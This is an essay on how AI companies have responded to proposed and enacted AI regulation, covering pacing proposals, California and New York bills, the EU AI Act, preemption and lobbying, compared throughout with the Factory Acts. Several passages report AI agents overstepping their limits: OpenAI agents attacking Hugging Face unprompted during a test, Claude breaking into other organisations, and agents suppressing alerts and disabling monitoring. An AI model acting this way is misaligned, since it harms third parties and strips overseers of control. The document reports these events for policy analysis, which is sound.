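Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also thinks restraint can sometimes benefit a company, through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Something similar can happen with customers. By this account, a careful company gets something back, as Robert Owen said he did when his rested workers spun nearly as much yarn.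 Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The second claim is harder to test because it depends on a company's belief that its own models are safer than its rivals', and every company can believe that about itself. If they all do, each will keep developing models for the sake of safety. A law could slow them down, but only if it also bound the less careful companies, including those in other countries.

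### Amodei's proposals for pacing

By September, Amodei was asking for AI progress itself to slow down. In 2023 he had thought this made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to help build its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, without being instructed to.

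He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such evaluators and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. It has since begun working with some evaluators. Banks already have a similar arrangement, in which supervisors from their regulators sometimes work alongside bank staff.

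On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into principles for a US law. He wanted risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement and a way to pace the most advanced models. He still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely.

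The speed limit is the easiest to measure. Amodei proposed that developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled at how short this was. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should stop. He now thought 85 would be more accurate than 50.

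Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Anthropic's wait would then add at most 84 days in total, while the proposed law would add between 360 and 540. The longer legal wait would make a real difference, and the gap roughly indicates how much more delay Anthropic says it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. Observers can easily check later whether Anthropic supports a bill that contains the longer wait.

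### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. The idea had been around for some weeks. In early October, Newton had found people at a conference in Berkeley discussing whether to limit how smart a model could be (*Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, 2026).

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles, that the limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that they wanted shared rules so cautious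 laboratories would not fall behind.

They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). That paper included OpenAI's own scores, even though they would show competitors where the company stood. A language model gives a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. If a model always gives the right fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would set the lowest perplexity a model was allowed to have.

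On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures for loss and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he had doubts about loss as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after a model's first stage of training, so it takes no account of the reinforcement learning that comes next, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable without changing its score. Kaplan thought the measure would push companies to do this, and that they could easily game it, for example by leaving the kind of writing used in the test out of the training data.

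The Ten Hours Act had a similar weakness until Parliament replaced its limit with one an inspector could check with a clock. Nobody has found an equally simple measure for AI, though Kaplan's willingness to publish Anthropic's figures suggests the two companies are at least interested in looking for one.

OpenAI's proposal has bigger problems than its choice of measure. Constantin notes that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limit. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, and he is right that it would not stop anyone from training anything yet. But Altman and Brockman did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If OpenAI's own researchers reported that they no longer could, the company would find it hard to justify continuing.

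### Antitrust law and the trouble with agreeing

American antitrust law makes it risky for the two leading companies to make an agreement between themselves, even though they now want roughly the same thing. Competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and a concern for safety does not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, which is very close to the argument about a race to the bottom in AI. Companies are much freer to lobby together for a law. An AI company that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has a legal reason to ask a government for rules, whatever its other motives.

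In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that he had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

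On 18 September, within about a week of the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued the companies in that headline. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers have to show that the companies had an agreement, because deciding separately to slow down would be legal even if they all made the same decision. Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with their rivals. Pachocki's plan may be easier to defend, because each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually.

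An antitrust waiver could harm customers, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models might start discussing prices too. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help honest companies without protecting a cartel, though it might not reassure them that an agreement as ambitious as a limit on capability would be legal.

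An international agreement can include governments without binding anyone. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could put off testing for years and still claim to have kept its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the companies that did could not count on all their main competitors to test anything.

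### How the requests compare

The table shows how specific each of the main proposals and agreements is, what penalty it carries and whether the company behind it would have to change what it does. The last column is a judgment based on the company's position at the time, and a later model or a stricter reading could change that judgment.

| Proposal or agreement | How specific | Penalty | Would the company have to change? |
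|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, licences and inspection, May 2023 | Powers described; threshold left open | Loss of a licence, or limits on use | Not for the models it was then selling |
| Anthropic, disclosure standard, 2025 | Publish safety policies and tests | Left to Congress | Very little |
| Anthropic, testing law, June 2026 | Tests and audits before release | Government blocks or reverses release | Yes; it would lose the final say |
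| Anthropic, embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Access like an employee's | None for its own pledge; it wants a law for competitors | Yes, and it has begun |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls, audits and board oversight | None | Probably some companies |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Testing "where appropriate"; no dates | None | Only if the company decides that testing is appropriate |
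| Anthropic, speed limit, November 2026 | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Would have the force of law | Yes; its own wait is 14 days |
| OpenAI, limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | Measure suggested; no number | None | Not until someone sets a limit |

Anthropic's requests became more demanding between 2025 and late 2026, while OpenAI's became less definite about enforcement than Altman's first request. This doesn't show that Anthropic is more sincere, because it dropped its promise to pause in the same year that it asked for a testing law, and a company that already spends heavily on testing might find such a law easier to meet than its rivals would. But critics can hold a company to a specific number. Häggström could attack Anthropic's 14-day figure within two days of its announcement because Amodei had committed to it.

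## How AI companies have acted on actual bills and laws

The Staffordshire pottery firms asked for a law, and then MPs who spoke for them tried to remove its half-time system. AI companies have had several chances to do the same since 2024, as legislators in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have drafted specific duties for them. The companies have responded with letters, proposed amendments, lobbyists and campaign money.

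Anthropic has usually come to support the state safety laws, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the most demanding one. But companies have generally become more supportive as the requirements were reduced to something closer to their existing practices.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer would have to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and pay for an outside audit every year. It could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

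OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. In an August letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that "actual regulation is on the table."

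Kwon's preference for a federal law was not new, since Altman had made his request to Congress in 2023. But the federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed a few weeks earlier dealt with research, standards and education, and none would have stopped a company from releasing a model. One of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would give a permanent legal basis to the federal office that evaluates AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a new version of that bill in a June 2026 draft, so Congress had not passed even this bill in two years.

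Google and Meta also objected to SB 1047. The bill posed a particular problem for Meta, which let anyone download and modify its models and would have been partly responsible for what other people did with them. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have covered his company, xAI. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed a burden on it, but he had also been warning about AI for years.

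Anthropic negotiated for changes to the bill, which originally created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general seek penalties for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. In July Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he removed the agency and limited penalties mainly to cases where a catastrophe had occurred. The quality of a company's safety plan would then count for or against it in court. Wiener accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain.

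Anthropic's lukewarm support depended on removing the part of the bill that most resembled a factory inspectorate. A factory inspector could summon an owner over an unfenced machine shaft before anyone was hurt. Under the amended bill, California would mostly have had to wait until harm occurred, although the attorney general could still go to court over an imminent threat. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a new agency might enforce the wrong ones. Amodei gave much the same reason in 2026 for not having asked for a stricter law earlier. The argument is reasonable, but we would also expect it from a company that did not want an inspector.

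The legislature passed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, though a smaller one used in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. The message doesn't show how much the companies' opposition influenced him.

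### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier draft also required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

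OpenAI wrote to Newsom that August, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September and said that it and other leading developers already did much of what the bill required. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI praised it for opening a path to harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

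The companies were only partly responsible for the lighter text. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report gave priority to disclosure and incident reporting. The companies were therefore deciding whether to support a bill that independent experts had already brought closer to what they wanted.

OpenAI's treatment of the bill's supporters looks worse. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for a small advocacy group, Encode, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him for his private messages about SB 53, among other things. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its lawsuit with Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief, and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. That might justify questions about funding, but it is a poor reason to ask for messages about a state bill.

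New York's RAISE Act shrank in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, although it applied only to developers that had spent very large sums on computing. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result and said they still wanted a federal law.

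| Text | Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Maximum penalty | Response from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for a repeat | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously positive |
| SB 53, as signed in 2025 | No | $1 million per violation | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Meta favourable after signature |
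| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | $10 million; $30 million for a repeat | Clark critical; Anthropic took no official position |
| RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | No | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | Anthropic and OpenAI both favourable |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the limit in SB 53. The companies welcomed the two texts with small penalties and no ban on release, and resisted the two that had both a ban and larger penalties. Four texts are a small sample, and the companies had other reasons to prefer the later ones, which were clearer and more alike. Still, someone who had read only the companies' general statements about the dangers of AI would have expected more enthusiasm for the stricter texts.

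SB 53 also lets each company write the framework it must obey. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under a law like this, a mill owner could have set his workers' hours himself, and the inspector could have prosecuted him only for exceeding them.

Companies can face accusations of breaking even the rules they write themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI said it had complied and that the group had misread ambiguous wording. A published rule gives a court a standard to judge the company against, but when the company drafts the rule itself, the wording may leave room for this kind of defence.

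In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for disasters involving their models if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic openly opposed it. Both companies say they want transparency, but OpenAI was willing to accept it in exchange for less liability. Their positions on the bill are better evidence of what each company wants than their speeches on the need for rules.

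### The European AI Act and its code of practice

OpenAI was lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2022, before most people had heard of the company. It told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate for licensing rules, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

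The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. All developers of general-purpose models have duties under it, mainly about documentation and copyright. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the California threshold.

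The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show how a developer could meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed all of it, though Google warned that the Act and the code might slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions overreach and saying other parts would harm innovation.

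Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act still applies to it. Signing was the simplest way to show compliance, so Meta must now convince the Commission by other means. xAI's choice is more informative because companies could sign parts of the code separately. It accepted the rules about catastrophic risks, which Musk had long said he wanted, and rejected the ones about what it puts into its models. At the end of 2025, it sued California over a separate law that makes developers publish information about their training data. A company can therefore sincerely want one kind of regulation while fighting another.

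### The fight over preemption

State laws matter in the United States because Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The bill offered no federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

OpenAI had asked the White House that March for a federal framework in which companies would cooperate voluntarily and be exempt from state AI laws. In May, a senator asked Altman about requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models. Altman said this would be disastrous, though he had proposed a licensing agency himself two years earlier. He may have changed his mind about the dangers or about Chinese competition, but his position also changed after real bills appeared and a president who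 disliked regulation took office. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban.

The White House and its allies in Congress tried again that winter to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the proposal met resistance from a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in". Trump then signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's stayed in force.

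In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that was closer to a bargain. It would displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but it would also put federal duties on frontier developers. DLA Piper thought it could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois had just passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

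Few groups were satisfied with the draft bill. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted the bill to displace fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

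A single phrase in the draft's definitions could matter a great deal. The text released by Representative Trahan's office in *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation partly by the anticipated benefits of a frontier model. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justified considerable risk, and it would usually know more than anyone else about both the benefits and the risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often blocked legislation.

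### The federal bills of 2026

Obernolte took the frontier rules out of the larger draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and the independent audits that Wiener had dropped from SB 53, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

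The Senate was discussing a stronger bill, whose terms Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Thune was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

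These terms are close to what Amodei had asked for in June, but the bill was not a good test of whether Anthropic meant it. The senators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Who runs the tests matters because a company can praise a power to block releases and then lobby for a testing arrangement under which the government would rarely use it.

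The Senate draft would apply only to the most capable models. Reuters, which first reported the terms, named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. Meta and xAI might therefore not be covered until they caught up. The three leading companies could reasonably complain about this, although any competitor that caught up would face the same rules.

The talks had stopped by the end of September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new year. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

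House committees had done more, approving eleven AI bills over the summer, but none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. The Senate did pass a narrower bill in January, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

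Politicians shared the blame for the delay with the companies. Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and the parties disagreed about how far federal law should override state law. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper was still complaining that the Senate had failed to act. In a letter published by his office (2026), he asked the two contenders to lead the Senate Democrats for a plan on their first day. He wanted outside evaluation of models and a special committee on AI, and he suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement.

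A ban would go much further than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has proposed. Any 2026 bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If the new Congress takes up a ban, Anthropic will have to say whether it prefers a strict law to none.

### Campaign money and lobbying

The companies' executives and investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, began in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The group wanted one national framework instead of differing state laws.

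Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly who was running for Congress. In its advertisements, the group attacked him over his earlier job at the data company Palantir and Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. It did not mention that its donors' dispute with him was about AI safety.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes federal preemption without strong federal rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the effort. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has criticised all three leading developers. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic may be a bootlegger giving money to the Baptists. The money does not make the Baptists wrong, but it is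 a reason to take some extra care with their statements about which company behaves best.

*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* had already called the contest a "$150 million war" over states' rights in December 2025. Leading the Future's $125 million was about six times Anthropic's gift, and Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, and OpenAI said it was not funding such groups itself, so the contest was not simply between OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, Brockman was helping to pay for a campaign against the author of a law that OpenAI had welcomed.

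The companies' registered lobbying of the federal government costs much less. The table gives the totals from their disclosure reports, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | About 3 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | About 3 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | About 26 |

Anthropic's single gift to Public First Action equalled more than six years of its lobbying spending at the 2025 rate. Meta's lobbying totals cover everything from privacy to children's safety, so we can't tell from them how much it spent on AI. Lobbying reports list the bills and subjects that a lobbyist discussed, but they don't have to include whether the company was for or against them. So Anthropic's and Meta's reports could look identical even if the companies lobbied on opposite sides of the same bill.

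A company may also influence policy in ways that do not appear in any filing. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mostly that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. They were reporting their impressions, and the study did not measure whether any company had changed a law. The interviews do suggest that a list of positions on published bills will miss proposals that nobody drafted because companies had already talked legislators out of them.

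### Who can inspect an AI company

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and some of its powers are comparable to those the first factory inspectors had over mills. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either through the interface that customers use or with deeper access that includes the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or breaking the safety rules.

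When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it expected to employ more than 140 people there. Only some of them will examine frontier models, because the office has many other jobs, including helping European companies use AI. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can warn the office about dangerous models. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the office has far more staff per company than Leonard Horner had per mill. But an AI inspector may need weeks and a great deal of computing to find out what a model can do, while a mill inspector could see a child working at a machine.

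American authorities have weaker rights of access. California's SB 53 created no inspectors, but the state's emergency office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can investigate and sue. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a small office in the state's financial regulator. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, and the Great American AI Act would establish the center in law.

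The size of the fines matters as much as the right of access. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would gain €50 million by releasing a model without the precautions the law requires. The maximum European fine for that company is €600 million, so it would do better to comply if it thought it had more than a one in twelve chance of paying the full amount. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would not deter it even if detection were certain. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may deter it more than the statutory penalty.

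Nobody yet knows how likely the Commission is to impose a large fine, because it had held the power for only four months by early December. In 1849, 16 years after Parliament appointed the first inspectors, Horner lost a series of cases, which made it clear that Lancashire magistrates would not convict over relays. Several contested cases will be needed to show whether European courts uphold the AI Office's decisions, and its right of access will remain untested until at least one company refuses to cooperate.

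### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The first test may come soon. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's Claude broke into those of three organisations. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

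Both companies had signed the whole code of practice, including its chapter on safety and security. Signing did not protect them from an inquiry, and the Commission can compare their actions with the commitments they signed.

Their best defence may be that the Act does not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's scope in October. If the agents were running unreleased models in a laboratory test, the exemption seems at first to cover what happened.

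One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this is weaker than it sounds. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is certainly operating outside the laboratory, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to attack anyone.

A better reply is that the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Legislators would have had little reason to mention development if nothing that happened during it could count. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which appears to be the same argument. The companies can answer that the duty begins only once a model is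 on the market, and that the exemption applies until then.

The last reply depends on facts the Commission was still collecting. If any of the agents used a model that was already on sale in Europe, the company could not claim the testing came before the model was released. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, which matters because the Act concerns systemic risks to the Union.

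If the companies win, the AI Act will have a large gap, because the Commission will be able to act only once a model goes on sale. Frontier developers run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. The summer's incidents happened in that period, and an agent might do damage before the Commission could act. The 1833 Act also had a gap. Inspectors could limit a child's hours but not a woman's, and Parliament took 11 years to change that.

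### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than its new AI law, SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta says that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

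SB 53 may not have suited the case well. Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and reports of the attack mention neither. Deception can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Unfair Competition Law is much broader and covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so Bonta can rely on what OpenAI told the public as well as what its agents did.

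California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total could still be large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. In an earlier case under the same law, California courts counted each misleading communication about pelvic implants as a violation, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court order requiring it to change its practices. The order could affect the company more than the money would, because a judge could punish it for disobeying.

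OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports its spokesperson as saying that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic's model also broke into other organisations. But similar offences at other Lancashire mills would not have been a defence for Henry Ashworth when Horner prosecuted him.

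Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If candid reports mainly supply material for lawsuits, a company's lawyers will advise it to publish less, and voluntary disclosure will become less useful just when regulators depend on it.

The investigation also showed why disclosure is not enough. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, at most a third. Bonta's office learned of the others only after it opened an investigation. These are the state's figures, no court has decided the case, and some of the incidents may have been too minor to publish.

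## How far the comparison between mills and AI companies holds

According to one manufacturer, nearly all the Staffordshire pottery firms came to value the Act they had opposed. AI companies may not come to value regulation in the same way, because they differ from mills in ways that could change the outcome.

### Lessons from the age of steam

Researchers who write about catastrophic risks from AI tend to draw analogies from nuclear history, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Others have drawn on the Industrial Revolution, but mostly on parts of it other than the Factory Acts.

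Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that governments should regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself. With railways, he says, they regulated charges and workers' safety rather than tracks and switches. This distinction is too simple, since the Factory Acts made owners fence their machinery. Wheeler's better point is that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave lawmakers time to catch up. He also assumed that human-like AI was far off, which now looks wrong and makes his point about time stronger.

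*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) uses American steamboats to criticise California's SB 1047. In 1838 Congress told inspectors to check that boilers were safe, but it did not define "safe". It left local judges to find the inspectors, though many people who understood steamboats had invested in them. An Act of 1852 listed the materials a boiler could contain and required pressure tests, but enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying more than 2,400 people, exploded on the Mississippi, killing an estimated 1,700. Congress set up a national inspection service six years later.

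Lindsey concludes that AI laws need precise standards, technical expertise and a central regulator. Parliament moved in the same direction between 1802, when it relied on magistrates, and 1833, when it appointed inspectors. Two countries abandoned local enforcement after it failed, which is decent evidence against it but doesn't show whether the owners came to accept the law.

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) focus more on workers' power in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. The real wages of Britain's handloom weavers fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, even though cotton was one of the country's most inventive industries. Acemoglu and Johnson blame both the power loom and the weavers' lack of a vote or a legal right to bargain together. They expect workers to gain from AI only if it creates new tasks for them and workers have enough power to claim a share of the profits.

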